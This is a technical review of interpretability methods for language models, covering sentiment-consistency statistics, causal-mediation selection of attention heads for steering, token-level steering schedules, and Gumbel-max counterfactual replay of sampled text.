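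The law of total variance distinguishes them. Let Y be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and let p(x) be the probability of a positive review given prompt x. Then

variance of Y = variance of p(x) across prompts + average over prompts of p(x)(1 − p(x))

The first term, the between-prompt variance, measures how much the chance of a positive review differs from prompt to prompt. The second term, the within-prompt variance, measures how much reviews generated from the same prompt differ because of sampler noise. Both imaginary models have a total variance of 0.25, which is entirely between prompts in the divided model and entirely within prompts in the coin model. Every prompt in the coin model leads to the same mix of sentiments, so a swap between prompts has no difference to transfer.

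The split applies to a set of reviews, not to any single one, and it depends on the choice of prompts. If someone tested the divided model only on prompts that lead to praise, both parts would be zero.

Ten reviews per prompt give only a rough estimate of p(x), so the observed rates differ between prompts even when the true probabilities are the same. For the coin model, the variance of the observed rates is 0.25/10 = 0.025, so a tenth of the total variance would look like an effect of the prompt. Subtracting the average of r(1 − r)/9 from the variance of the observed rates, where r is each prompt's observed positive rate, corrects for this.

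### Measuring consistency

A simpler measure is the majority share, the fraction of the ten reviews that have the most common label. Zur plotted this for his prompts. The measure overstates consistency because whichever label happens to lead counts as the majority. In ten fair coin flips, the more common side comes up 5 + 1260/1024 = 6.23 times on average, so the coin model gets an average majority share of 62.3%. With three equally likely labels, the average is 49.3%.

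Pairwise agreement avoids this problem. It is the fraction of all pairs of reviews from one prompt that have the same label. With k positive reviews out of ten,

agreement = [k(k − 1) + (10 − k)(9 − k)] / 90

When ten reviews split seven to three, the majority share is 70%, but agreement, the fraction of pairs of reviews with the same sentiment, is only 53%. If each review is positive with probability p, the expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)² regardless of the number of reviews, so it is 50% for the coin model, where p = 1/2. Averaged over prompts, expected agreement equals 1 minus twice the within-prompt variance.

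High agreement between reviews from the same prompt still doesn't prove that the prompt matters. If a model has a 0.9 probability of writing a positive review on every prompt, two reviews from the same prompt agree 82% of the time, but so do two reviews from different prompts. The gap between these two agreement rates measures the prompt's effect, and it equals twice the variance across prompts in the probability of a positive review.

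| | Divided | Coin | Cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Between-prompt variance | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Within-prompt variance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Average majority share of ten | 100% | 62.3% | 90% |
| Agreement, same prompt | 100% | 50% | 82% |
| Agreement, different prompts | 50% | 50% | 82% |

Zur describes consistency as how often the generated reviews share a sentiment, which could mean either average majority share or pairwise agreement. If his 60% is an average majority share with two labels, the model is no more consistent than a coin. If "unknown" is a third label, that share is above the 49.3% expected from three equally likely labels. If the 60% is pairwise agreement with two labels, and every prompt is equally consistent, the model generates the more likely sentiment for each prompt with a probability of 0.72.

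### The most a perfect swap can score

Suppose that a swap works perfectly, so that the base run now expresses each service sentiment s with the source prompt's own probability q(s). For one sampled review and an intended sentiment t,

chance of success = q(t) ≤ the largest q(s)

Averaged over all pairs, the score can't exceed the average probability of each source prompt's most likely sentiment. This limit is the model's true consistency, which the majority share of ten samples overstates. If the researcher takes the intended sentiment from another sampled review of the source prompt, the expected score is the pairwise agreement, which is the average of Σ q(s)², where q(s) is the probability of sentiment s given the source prompt. The pairwise agreement never exceeds the limit.

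The highest score a swap can get is 100% for the divided model and 50% for the coin model. In the coin model, a swap that does nothing also scores 50%, so a perfect swap and a useless one get the same score. Where the model gives one sentiment a probability of 0.72, the highest possible score is 72%.

The component accounts for two-thirds of what is possible (Zur's 40% divided by his 60%) only if a useless swap would score zero and 60% is the true ceiling, and neither has been established.

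Some scores exceed the model's own performance. Wu and colleagues got an interchange accuracy of 0.90 for one causal model, although Alpaca's accuracy on the task was 0.85, and they suggest that a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state. The proof above doesn't rule this out, because it covers only swaps that reproduce the source prompt's tendency, not swaps that strengthen it. A swap in Zur's model that scored above the ceiling would be useful for steering but would not faithfully copy the source prompt's effect.

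Greedy decoding raises the maximum achievable interchange accuracy by removing random sampling. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, define interchange accuracy on greedy output, but their training target is better suited to sampled text. They list the possible answers and, in the simplest case, train the swap so that the base run gives each answer the same probability as the source run did. For a four-option question, the target might be 82% for one option and 6% for each of the others.

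A researcher can estimate how often a model's reviews are positive by sampling them, since the probability of a positive sentiment can't be read off directly like that of a short answer. Suppose the rate is 0.28 for the base prompt, 0.72 for the source prompt and 0.50 after the swap. The swap has moved the rate halfway from the base prompt's to the source prompt's, although 0.50 on its own would look like chance.

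Another option is to test only prompts on which the model is reliable. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) keep only inputs that the model gets right, so that they don't mistake a failed task for a failed interpretation. They also show how an average can mislead. In a logic task, one alignment had an interchange accuracy of about 0.78, but it worked well for swaps among inputs where part of the formula made no difference to the answer and poorly for swaps between these inputs and the rest. Zur's 40% could likewise combine near-perfect results on some prompts with chance results on others. He could check by keeping only prompts for which ten sampled reviews all have the same sentiment. A prompt that produces positive and negative reviews equally often would pass this filter about twice in a thousand tries, but a prompt that produces one sentiment with probability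 0.8 would pass only 11% of the time, so he would need to start with many prompts.

### Errors in the labels

The ceiling also depends on the classifier. Abraham and colleagues tested RoBERTa models that labelled the four aspects, and the models' macro-F1 scores (an average of per-label accuracy measures) ranged from 0.88 to 0.90. Those tests used reviews written by people, and Zur's classifier may do better or worse on generated ones.

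Suppose the sentiment labels are wrong for one review in ten, at random. The divided model always gives the same sentiment for a given prompt, but its measured positive rates would be 0.9 and 0.1. Its agreement would fall from 100% to 82%, and a perfect swap would score 90%. The measured variance would be 0.16 between prompts and 0.09 within them. So 36% of the total would look like sampling luck, even though no draw had affected the sentiment.

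Systematic errors can have the opposite effect and hide variation. If the classifier counts praise for the food as praise for the service, it can give the same label to ten reviews that differ in their sentiment about the waiter. A swap that makes the whole review more cheerful would then count as a successful change to the service sentiment. Measuring the food sentiment before and after the swap would help detect this. Zur names the other aspects as a topic for future work.

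### Did the tuning create the mechanism?

Zur argues that the model makes a decision, citing its fairly consistent reviews and the fact that the prompt doesn't state the sentiment. The cheerful model shows that consistency alone is not enough to establish a decision. Zur's prompts also hint at the sentiment, because the earlier review reveals the reviewer's opinion of the service. The model has to recognize this opinion and express it again, which is a real computation but a narrower one than choosing a sentiment without any hint.

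The tuning trained the model to make this connection, so the component that DAS found may be a product of the tuning and may tell us little about how the original Phi-3 mini writes reviews. One could test this by applying the learned rotation to the untuned model, with a ceiling calculated from that model's own consistency. If the swap still worked, the tuning probably strengthened a mechanism that was already there. If it failed, the tuning might have created the mechanism or only moved it to other directions. A new search on the untuned model could help distinguish these cases, but Zur reports neither test.

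It's also unclear whether the component represents sentiment at all. In their word-meaning task, Geiger and colleagues found what appeared to be a representation of whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A further search split it almost perfectly into representations of the two words. Zur's component could instead carry a phrase from the earlier review, such as "rude waiter", which later layers turn into a complaint. He could test this by swapping between source reviews that criticize the service in different words. If the component stores only the sentiment, these swaps should change little.

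### Contrasts, positions and luck

Zur ends with three open questions, one of which is how to set up a contrast that gives the right signal. A review has no counterpart to the two names in the IOI task, and his loss used only the edited review. He suggests adding a review with the opposite sentiment, as in methods that train models on preferred and rejected responses. The next section discusses these methods.

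He also asks whether a single mechanism produces positive sentiment and becomes active again at each new token. The variance split is a reason to look beyond the prompt. The prompt's activations are the same for all ten reviews, so they can explain only differences between prompts. If one review turns negative and the other nine are positive, the difference must arise after sampling begins.

Zur's last question is how much of a text comes down to the "luck of the draw". Within-prompt variance measures this for the sentiment of reviews across a set of prompts, but it can't explain the sentiment of an individual review. Zur suggests that a search over possible samples could complement the study of activations.

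## Comparing two whole responses to find the responsible components

Zur's idea of scoring a review against one with the opposite sentiment resembles Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), a method he worked on. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and two colleagues (2026) use it to look for the attention heads that make a response verse instead of prose, a property that no single token reveals. GCM takes one complete response of each kind and measures how much patching one head shifts probability from one response to the other.

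### Building the pairs

Each pair starts with two prompts that differ at one token position. The group wrote or generated 50 pairs for each of three tasks:

- Refusal: "Instructions to plant a flower" and "Instructions to plant a bomb".
- Sycophancy: a request to critique a haiku, in which the user either loves or hates the poem.
- Verse: a question such as "What is truth?" with an instruction to respond in prose or in verse.

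The model answers each prompt with greedy decoding, in up to 128 tokens, and a second model checks that only one of the answers has the property. The prompts differ at only one token, so their positions line up for patching. The responses don't need to be aligned token by token, because the method uses only the total log-probability of each.

The prompts limit what the method can find. The verse prompts are direct instructions, which Zur avoided in the review project. In the refusal pairs, "bomb" changes the topic as well as the harmfulness, so a head that merely copies the word "bomb" could score well by raising the probability of a refusal that mentions bombs.

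### Scoring and steering the heads

The software patches a head's output on the contrasting prompt (say, the one asking for verse) into a run on the original prompt and computes

score = log P(contrasting response | original prompt, patch) − log P(original response | original prompt, patch)

Both terms are summed log-probabilities of fixed texts. The group describes the score as an increase, although the formula doesn't subtract the unpatched difference. That difference is the same for every head, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking, but a negative score doesn't mean that patching the head lowered the odds of the verse response relative to the prose one. Suppose the difference is −40 without a patch and −30 with it. The patch has raised those odds by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, but that exact verse response is still e^30 times less probable than the prose one.

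Because the responses are fixed texts, GCM can compute a gradient and use attribution patching, the faster approximation described earlier. The printed formula subtracts the contrasting activation from the original one, which would reverse the ranking. This is presumably a misprint, since the variant performs as well as exact patching. In a third variant, called knockout, the software sets a head's output to zero, so it needs no contrasting prompt.

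The group compared these rankings with choosing heads at random and with rankings from linear probes. For the latter, they trained a classifier on each head's activation at the last token of the response and ranked the heads by classifier accuracy.

They then steered the top-ranked heads while the model processed the prompt. Difference-in-means steering adds the usual difference between two averages, scaled by α. Mean steering replaces the head's output with its scaled average output on the contrasting prompts. A third method, representation fine-tuning (ReFT), learns a small edit from examples that pair the original prompt with the contrasting response.

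### How well the chosen heads work

The experiments used three open models, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-13B and SOLAR-10.7B. For each combination of model, task, ranking and steering method, the group tried 12 shares of heads, from 1% to 100%, and ten values of α. A steered response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the property, for fluency and for relevance.

The table gives success rates from the February 2026 version of the paper, which the group revised in April. The first column averages over all settings. The other two show the best result at any α with difference-in-means steering on Qwen.

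| Ranking | Average | Refusal, 5% of heads | Verse, at most 10% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Attribution patching | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Knockouts | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Probes | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Random | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

The averages are low partly because they include settings too weak to have an effect and settings strong enough to ruin the text. With well-chosen settings, steering at most 5% of the heads worked at least 80% of the time on every task and model except refusal on SOLAR. *CausalDetox* (2026) also found that causal selection worked better. In a human evaluation of 60 generations, steering causally selected heads reduced toxicity by 23.3%, compared with 15.4% for probe-selected heads.

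GCM compares less well in the verse column. One random set containing 6% of Qwen's heads reached 0.98, although random sets of 4% and 5% failed at every strength. Picking the best of ten random sets favours the random baseline, but the results vary so much that one random set per size is a poor guide to how a typical set would perform. On Qwen's verse task, mean steering also worked better with heads selected by the probes (0.45 on average) than with those selected by activation patching (0.20).

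Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that at least one GCM variant significantly beat the baselines in 94% of comparisons with difference-in-means steering, 78% with mean steering and 44% with ReFT. These percentages overstate how reliable any single variant is, because a comparison counted if any of the three variants beat the baselines.

*Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis* was an earlier version, presented at a workshop in July 2025. In it, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues called the method contrastive causal mediation and reported that all three variants consistently outperformed the baselines. But in the 2026 paper, knockouts do worse on average than both probes and random choice.

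Choosing heads was sometimes unnecessary. Steering all of Qwen's heads at once succeeded 94% of the time on refusal and 100% of the time on sycophancy and verse, at low values of α. The group suggests that selection may matter more for finer-grained properties or for steering several properties at once, which is plausible. On these tasks, though, successful steering is weak evidence that the method has found the responsible heads.

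A steered model also may not behave as it would on an ordinary input. In one of the examples, a steered model declines to write a speech promoting peace because the speech might glorify violence. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) warns that steering can push activations outside the range that real inputs produce, and that it may show how to control a network without showing how it reasons. This objection applies more to the steering tests, which use α as high as 10, than to GCM's ranking step, which patches in values from real prompts.

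On other datasets, the success rate was 40–80% for refusal on harmless instructions, 20–80% for verse on creative-writing prompts, and only 10–30% for sycophancy on prompts from experts who stated an opinion.

### Can two texts stand for all the others?

GCM avoids the random draw by fixing both texts in advance. Its score measures a shift in the odds between those two texts, but someone interested in verse or sentiment wants the shift between two large sets of texts. The two-token reviews from earlier show how much these shifts can differ. The opening edit (more "Sadly") and the continuation edit (more "bad" after "The") lowered the positive rate equally. The table shows the change in the log-odds of positive against negative for two choices of pair and for all reviews together.

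| Texts compared | Opening edit | Continuation edit |
|---|---|---|
| "The good" and "Sadly bad" | −1.25 | −0.47 |
| "The good" and "The bad" | 0 | −1.39 |
| All positive and all negative reviews | −0.85 | −0.85 |

The opening edit looks nearly three times as important as the continuation edit in the first pair and completely irrelevant in the second. Both responses in the second pair have the same opening, so comparing them can't show the effect of changing it. Averaging over 50 pairs of prompts helps only if the errors differ from pair to pair. If every verse response opens in the same way, the average has the same bias.

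More responses per prompt would help. The probability of a positive review is the sum of P(text) over all positive texts, and differentiating the logarithm of that sum gives

gradient of log P(positive) = average over positive texts of [ gradient of log P(text) ]

where each text counts in proportion to how often the model writes it from the prompt. The same holds for negative texts, and subtracting the two averages gives the gradient of the log-odds for the property itself. GCM's gradient variant has this form, with a single response in place of each average. A researcher could sample many reviews from the original prompt, sort them with a classifier and use them all.

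This works only if the original prompt produces both kinds of text. A model told to respond in prose may never produce a verse answer in a thousand samples, which is a practical reason to take the verse response from the other prompt. That response is on-policy for the prompt that produced it but off-policy for the prose prompt, where GCM scores it. After three lines of verse, the model will probably continue in verse whichever head the researcher patches. The score could then depend mostly on the first few tokens, even though it covers 128 tokens.

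*COMPASS* (2026) selects heads using only the first generated token. It defines a target direction that favours first tokens likely to precede a correct answer, then steers the heads whose contributions align with that direction. This consistently improved accuracy on short-answer maths problems in three open models, apparently because the models began to derive the answer instead of stating it immediately. GCM's baselines don't include a first-token score, so its results don't show that scoring 128 tokens finds better heads than scoring one.

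### Two responses from the same prompt

In all three GCM tasks, the prompt is supposed to determine whether the response has the property, much like the divided model in the review example, where some prompts always lead to praise and others never do. Greedy decoding hides any remaining variation, so the results don't show how often a sampled answer to the prose prompt would be in verse.

Suppose instead that a researcher wants to know why one prompt produced both a positive and a negative review. If she uses the reviews as GCM's two responses, the "original" and "contrasting" prompts are identical. Every patch then replaces an activation with itself, so all heads get the same score, and the scores don't explain why the sampler produced the negative review.

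Knockouts would still give different scores, because they don't need a second prompt. They could show which heads the model relies on to make one review more probable than the other, including heads that respond to words already in the text. But they wouldn't account for the random draw that put those words there. They were also the least successful variant in the steering tests.

### Steering once or at every token

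Zur also asked whether a mechanism for positive sentiment becomes active again at each new token. GCM steers only the prompt's positions, and the effect lasts through the response. This doesn't answer the question, because each new token can depend on both the altered prompt activations and the verse already written.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, steer the generated tokens instead and vary only which ones they steer. At each token, the activation h becomes h + mαv, where m is 1 if the token is steered and 0 otherwise. Every method uses the same direction v and strength α, and a budget fixes the share of tokens steered. The direction comes from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into more interpretable features.

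Their simpler method, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), spends the budget on tokens whose activations align least with the target. Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) also takes recent tokens into account:

chance of steering = base rate + a × current shortfall + b × average recent shortfall

The shortfall is the gap between the desired alignment and the actual one. The weights a and b are fixed, and the software limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. A long drift from the target therefore leads to more steering than a single off-target word.

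The group tested both methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, trying to reduce toxicity or induce fear or sadness. With small budgets, CFP and CLABS moved a classifier's score two to three times as far as random selection did. For the two emotions, steering about half the tokens with CLABS achieved 89–92% of the effect of steering every token. CLABS also damaged the text less than steering every token did. In a separate test of toxicity steering on Gemma, perplexity (lower for more fluent text) rose from 23.0 to 41.2 when the group steered every token, but only to 23.9 when they used CLABS to steer half of them.

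The results fit best with repeated influence that is stronger at some tokens than at others. As Eshraghi and colleagues point out, if each steered token contributed equally, only the number of steered tokens would matter, but other factors clearly matter too. If the mechanism acted just once, steering a few well-placed tokens should produce nearly the full effect, yet the effect kept growing with the budget.

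These results are still indirect evidence about the model's own mechanism. CLABS skips many tokens because they already align with the target, but they may align because earlier steering put frightened words into the prefix. The classifier may also score a passage with a few frightened sentences almost the same as one that is frightened throughout. A more direct test would be to steer only the first ten generated tokens and check whether the fear fades afterward.

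Steering at the points where the next-token probabilities were most uncertain worked especially badly with small budgets. The random draw influences the wording most at these points, but all the likely next words can still lead to the same sentiment.

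## Rerunning a text with the same random draws

Patching between prompts can't explain why a single prompt produces both positive and negative reviews. Another approach is to take a finished review, edit the network or a word of the text, and generate again with the same random draws. Any difference then comes from the edit rather than from new draws. But the edit also changes the probabilities, which makes it hard to decide what counts as the same draws.

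### Pearl's three levels

Pearl's interventions and counterfactuals are the upper two of three levels of causal question, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one below. The invented reviews illustrate them:

- **Association.** Do reviews that open with "Sadly" tend to be negative? Counting existing reviews shows that 90% of them are, compared with 20% of those that open with "The".
- **Intervention.** How often would an edited network write positive reviews? The opening edit lowers the probability of "The" from 0.7 to 0.4, and new samples would show the positive rate falling from 0.59 to 0.38.
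- **Counterfactual.** This particular review opened with "The" and praised the restaurant. Would it still have done so under the edited network?

The question "What would this particular text have been if something had been different?" belongs to the third level, counterfactuals, so we can't answer it by drawing new samples. The answer also depends on how the sampler turns random draws into tokens.

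In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that interpretability research often makes stronger claims than its evidence supports. A probe that predicts refusals, or a patch that changes how often they occur, doesn't show what would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it granted. They consider such counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. These claims are easier to check for a language model than for most systems, because a researcher who has the weights and a log of the random numbers can rerun it, though many texts come without such a log.

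### The Gumbel-max trick

The simple sampler from earlier lays the tokens' probabilities end to end and checks where a single random number falls. Gumbel-max sampling instead draws a separate noise value g(v) for every token v in the vocabulary, adds it to the logit z(v) and takes the largest sum:

token = the v with the largest z(v) + g(v)

The noise values are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, in which a value g is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Software can compute each value as −log(−log u), where u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1.

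This sampler gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Token v wins with score x if its own score is x and every other score is lower. The density of v's score at x is e^(z(v) − x) · exp(−e^(z(v) − x)), and each rival w stays below x with probability exp(−e^(z(w) − x)). Multiplying these together and adding up over all x gives

P(v wins) = ∫ e^(z(v) − x) · exp(−S e^(−x)) dx, where S = Σ e^(z(w))

Substituting s = e^(−x) turns this into e^(z(v)) times the integral of e^(−Ss) from 0 to infinity, which is e^(z(v)) / S.

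In the example, the original network writes "The" if the noise for "Sadly" minus the noise for "The" is less than log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. After the edit, this difference must be less than log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. If the noise is 0.2 for "The" and 0.5 for "Sadly", the difference is 0.3, so the original network writes "The" and the edited network writes "Sadly".

### Recovering the noise

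Chatzi and colleagues record the draws by storing the state of the random number generator at each step as the model writes. Each state takes 16 integers in the PyTorch library, so they don't have to store a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. Reusing the original seed would not be enough, because the rerun starts from a longer input and would match the draws to the wrong tokens.

Ravfogel and colleagues handle texts without a record. The text doesn't reveal the exact noise, but it narrows it down, since the observed token must have had the highest score at each position. Their algorithm draws noise that fits:

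1. Run the original network over the text to get the logits at every position.
2. At each position, draw the winning score from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log S.
3. Draw every other token's score from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the winning score.
4. Subtract the logits from the scores, which leaves the noise.
5. Generate with the edited network, adding the same noise at each position and taking the largest sum. If the new text outlasts the original, continue with fresh noise.

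Replaying the inferred noise through the unedited network returns the original text. With the edited network, each newly inferred set of noise can give a different text, so one original has a distribution of counterfactual versions. In the example, "The" stays with probability 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

### Three answers that fit the same data

The chance that "The" survives the edit depends on the sampler. Some software may sort the tokens from most to least likely before laying their probabilities end to end, since top-p sampling ranks them anyway. In that case, "The" originally covers the range from 0 to 0.7. After the edit, "Sadly" is more likely and covers 0 to 0.6, so "The" moves to 0.6 to 1. Only values of u between 0.6 and 0.7 give "The" both times, so if "The" was drawn originally, the chance of drawing it again is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14.

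The table also follows the two-token review "The good" through the opening edit, which leaves the verdict probabilities after each opening unchanged.

| Rerun | "The" survives | "The good" stays positive |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max noise, replayed | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Fresh noise | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Most likely token first, u replayed | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The original network opens with "The" in 70% of runs, and the edited network does in 40%. Both can open with "The" in at most 40% of runs, and they must in at least 10%, because 70% and 40% add up to 110%. So among the runs where the original network opens with "The", the share where the edited network does too is between 0.14 (10/70) and 0.57 (40/70).

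In all three cases, the original network writes "The" 70% of the time and the edited one 40% of the time. No amount of text from the two networks could show which answer is right. Oberst and Sontag (2019) faced the same problem in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, when they asked whether a patient would have fared better under a different treatment policy. Data on how often each treatment works don't determine what would have happened to one patient, so an answer requires assumptions, which they say "cannot be tested by data".

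Unlike a patient, a sampler is a program, and anyone with its code can see how it works. If the random draws are also recorded, there is a fact about what this software would have written under different conditions. But that fact may not be interesting, since an answer that depends on whether the software sorted its tokens does little to explain why the network praised the restaurant.

Averages avoid the problem because the positive rate after the edit is 0.38 under every sampler. Replay can also make the drop of 0.21 easier to measure. With 100 reviews from each network, the standard error of the drop is about 0.07 with fresh noise and 0.04 with Gumbel-max replay, because Gumbel-max leaves most reviews unchanged. It would be 0.09 with the sorting sampler, so a poor choice of sampler makes replay less precise than fresh noise.

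### The case for Gumbel-max

Oberst and Sontag defend Gumbel-max with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Suppose the sampler picked token i, and an edit changes the probabilities from p to q. Another token j may replace i only if

q(j)/p(j) > q(i)/p(i)

For the token to change from i to j, the edit must have increased j's probability relative to i's. If an edit raises the probability of "The" from 0.7 to 0.8, a review that opened with "The" should keep its opening, whereas fresh noise would change it 2 times in 10. Gumbel-max meets the condition because a winning token stays ahead of any rival whose logit rises by no more than its own. With two tokens, the condition allows only one answer, which here is 0.57.

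Larger vocabularies leave more room. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, the sampler originally picked option B:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If a sampler lists the options in alphabetical order, reusing the same random draw changes the result from B to C, even though C has become less likely and B has not. If it lists D before C, the result changes to D instead. Requiring stability rules out the change to C, and that seems right. Gumbel-max keeps B with probability 0.77 and otherwise switches to D. One could also design a rule for this comparison that always keeps B, by moving probability only from options that lost some to options that gained some. That rule is stable too, so stability doesn't settle whether the probability of keeping B should be 0.77 or 1.

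*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) describes an alternative sampler that uses a table of Gumbel values for each draw and has its own procedure for inferring them. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that Gumbel-max is not the only stable choice, but they also argue for it using the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's model of decisions, in which a person adds independent random noise to the value of each option and picks the highest total. If the noise has the same distribution for every option, only Gumbel noise produces softmax probabilities for three or more options. This is a good reason to choose Gumbel noise if one accepts Thurstone's model, but Ravfogel and colleagues justify the model mainly by precedent, and sampling software does not have to follow it.

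Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that whether stability is suitable depends on the application and that it can allow counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. Top-p and top-k sampling can also break the guarantee, because a token may drop out of the permitted set when other tokens gain probability.

### Side effects of narrow edits

Ravfogel and colleagues used replay to check whether edits to GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B aimed at one fact or trait also changed other text. They used MEMIT, a method that rewrites a fact through a small change to the weights, to change the Louvre's location to Rome in one copy of GPT2-XL and the koala's habitat to New Zealand in another. They also steered the models towards honesty or a different gender, and compared Llama 3 with its instruction-tuned version.

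Ravfogel and colleagues gave the original models the first five words of each of 500 Wikipedia sentences and had them generate up to 25 more tokens. They then inferred the noise and replayed it through the altered models. Few of these texts would be about the Louvre or koalas, so an edit that affected only those subjects should leave almost all of them unchanged.

MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance of 10–15% of the text. For each MEMIT edit, four of five randomly sampled texts were reproduced word for word. In one exception, the koala edit had the strange side effect of changing a species' stated native range from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy. Instruction tuning could replace one error with another. Llama 3 wrongly described an academic as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the tuned version wrongly described him as a politician.

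However, the edit distance depends on both how often the edit to the network changes a token choice and how far the text drifts afterwards. If an edit gives each token only a 1% chance of changing, 22% of 25-token texts will diverge somewhere, and one early change can alter everything after it. One could separate these effects by feeding the original text through the edited network and counting the positions where the same noise would now pick a different token.

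A second test used 75 sentences in which GPT2-XL had mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. After replay through the Louvre edit, 54.6% placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. The 45.4% probably overstates how often the edited model would produce "Paris" in fresh samples, because selecting sentences that mention Paris also selects noise that favours "Paris". Similarly, "The" in the review example survives with probability 0.57, although its ordinary probability is 0.40.

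Other parts of these sentences changed too. In one, the Louvre's founder changed from "Bernard le Gendre" to "Pope Hadrian". Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such changes to side effects of the edit or to the model's associations between places and other content. The second explanation seems likely here, because a pope is a more natural founder once "Rome" is in the text, even if the edit had no other effect.

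### Changing one word of the text

Chatzi and colleagues edit the text without changing the network. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but loses the love of her crew and family. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and reran the model with the same random draws. The next sentence stayed the same, but the story soon diverged, and Maeve was reunited with her lost love. With new draws, the wording changed after only a few tokens. With the original draws, deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words.

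If the sampler is Gumbel-max, the name determined the ending for this particular noise. Finding out whether captains called Maeve get happy endings more often requires sampling many fresh continuations for each name and comparing how often they end happily.

The group then tested 2,000 prompts from real chats on Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. In each answer, they replaced one random token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half, which gave 4,000 altered answers per model. Replay produced text closer to the original than fresh noise did, even under top-p and top-k, which don't guarantee stability. On Llama, they also tried a sampler that lays probabilities end to end in a fixed order. Its texts were also closer to the originals than those from fresh noise, but less close than those from Gumbel-max. These results show that Gumbel-max preserves wording well, but they are not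 evidence that its counterfactuals are the true ones.

Chatzi and colleagues also looked for bias in fictional census records generated by Llama. Among the 114 people with a non-zero income, men and women had the same median income. When the researchers switched each person's sex and replayed the noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Given enough samples, fresh noise would also reveal the average effect, which is the same for any sampler. But the result for most men depends on the sampler, because a different one could change different people's incomes while leaving the average the same.

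### The same word or the same meaning?

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object that token-level replay favours the observed word whatever it means in its new context. In their example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In a different scene, with a lion, option 2 is to face the animal. Replay makes the model more likely to pick "2" again, so its cautious choice with the bear raises the probability of a reckless one with the lion.

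Rerunning a review with the same random draws can reverse its sentiment. Suppose "The soup was" continues with "cold" or "warm", each with probability 0.5, and the probabilities stay the same when someone changes "soup" to "beer". Token-level replay always keeps "cold", so it turns every complaint about cold soup into praise for cold beer. To preserve the sentiment, the rerun would have to change "cold" to "warm". With fresh random draws, the review would still be a complaint half the time.

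Pona and colleagues propose to infer the noise for the meaning instead of the tokens:

1. Choose labels for the property that matters, such as caution or a person's profession, and label the original text.
2. Infer the noise that would explain this label, and use it to find the label's probabilities in the altered setting.
3. Choose among the texts the altered model could write, giving more weight to those that fit the resulting label.

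The labels can come from a trained classifier or a second language model. The method needs many sampled texts but no access to logits.

In a test on 250 biographies, they steered GPT2-XL from male towards female subjects. The most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with token-level replay. In another test, they replaced the last token of a prompt, and the emotion of the text that followed changed in 2% of cases with their method and 32% with token-level replay. The gap was smaller when a language model generated the categories, at 12% and 38% for the biographies and 27% and 54% for the second test.

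These figures favour the new method partly by design, since the method uses the observed label to choose the new text and the test then checks whether that label stayed the same. The emotion classifier is also fairly weak, with an F1 score of 0.63. A low rate of change isn't always better, because if steering really makes a model write about nurses instead of surgeons, a faithful rerun should show that change.

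The remedy suits questions about sentiment better than token-level replay does, but it still requires a choice of labels that can't be tested. For example, rerunning the soup sentence produces "warm beer" if it is labeled by sentiment and "cold beer" if it is labeled by temperature. Both reruns match the same probabilities.

### When the texts no longer line up

Each token-level noise value is tied to a token and a position, such as "soup" at position six. If the altered text is one token longer by that point, the noise that led the model to pick "soup" still applies at position six, where the model is now choosing a different part of the sentence.

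The effect can be large, because an unlikely word is chosen only when its noise is unusually favourable, and replay reuses that noise. Suppose the original contained a word that had a probability of 0.01, and the altered text is now in an unrelated sentence where that word again has a probability of 0.01 but all the other likely words are different. Gumbel-max replay will pick the word about half the time. Even if its probability there is only 0.0001, replay will pick it about 1% of the time, a hundred times as often as usual. A rerun can therefore repeat words from the original in places where the new context gives no particular reason for them.

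The reruns are still statistically valid, because averaged over many originals they have the same distribution as fresh text from the altered model. But they no longer have "the same luck" in the everyday sense, just as two card games that begin with identical decks stop matching once one player draws an extra card. Instead of counting token positions through the whole text, the software could restart the count at every sentence, which would leave the model's probabilities unchanged but produce different counterfactual texts.

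Sometimes there is no noise to reuse. If the lion scene offers four options and the bear scene only three, nothing in the original determines the noise for the fourth. Pona and colleagues set it to zero in their token-level comparison. They needed to do this to run the comparison, but it has no deeper justification.

*Gumbel Machine* uses recovered noise for a more practical purpose, to write an improved version of a student's text that stays close to the original. It matches noise by token position, switches to fresh noise when the student's text runs out, and multiplies the recovered noise by a strength β:

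token = the v with the largest z(v) + β g(v)

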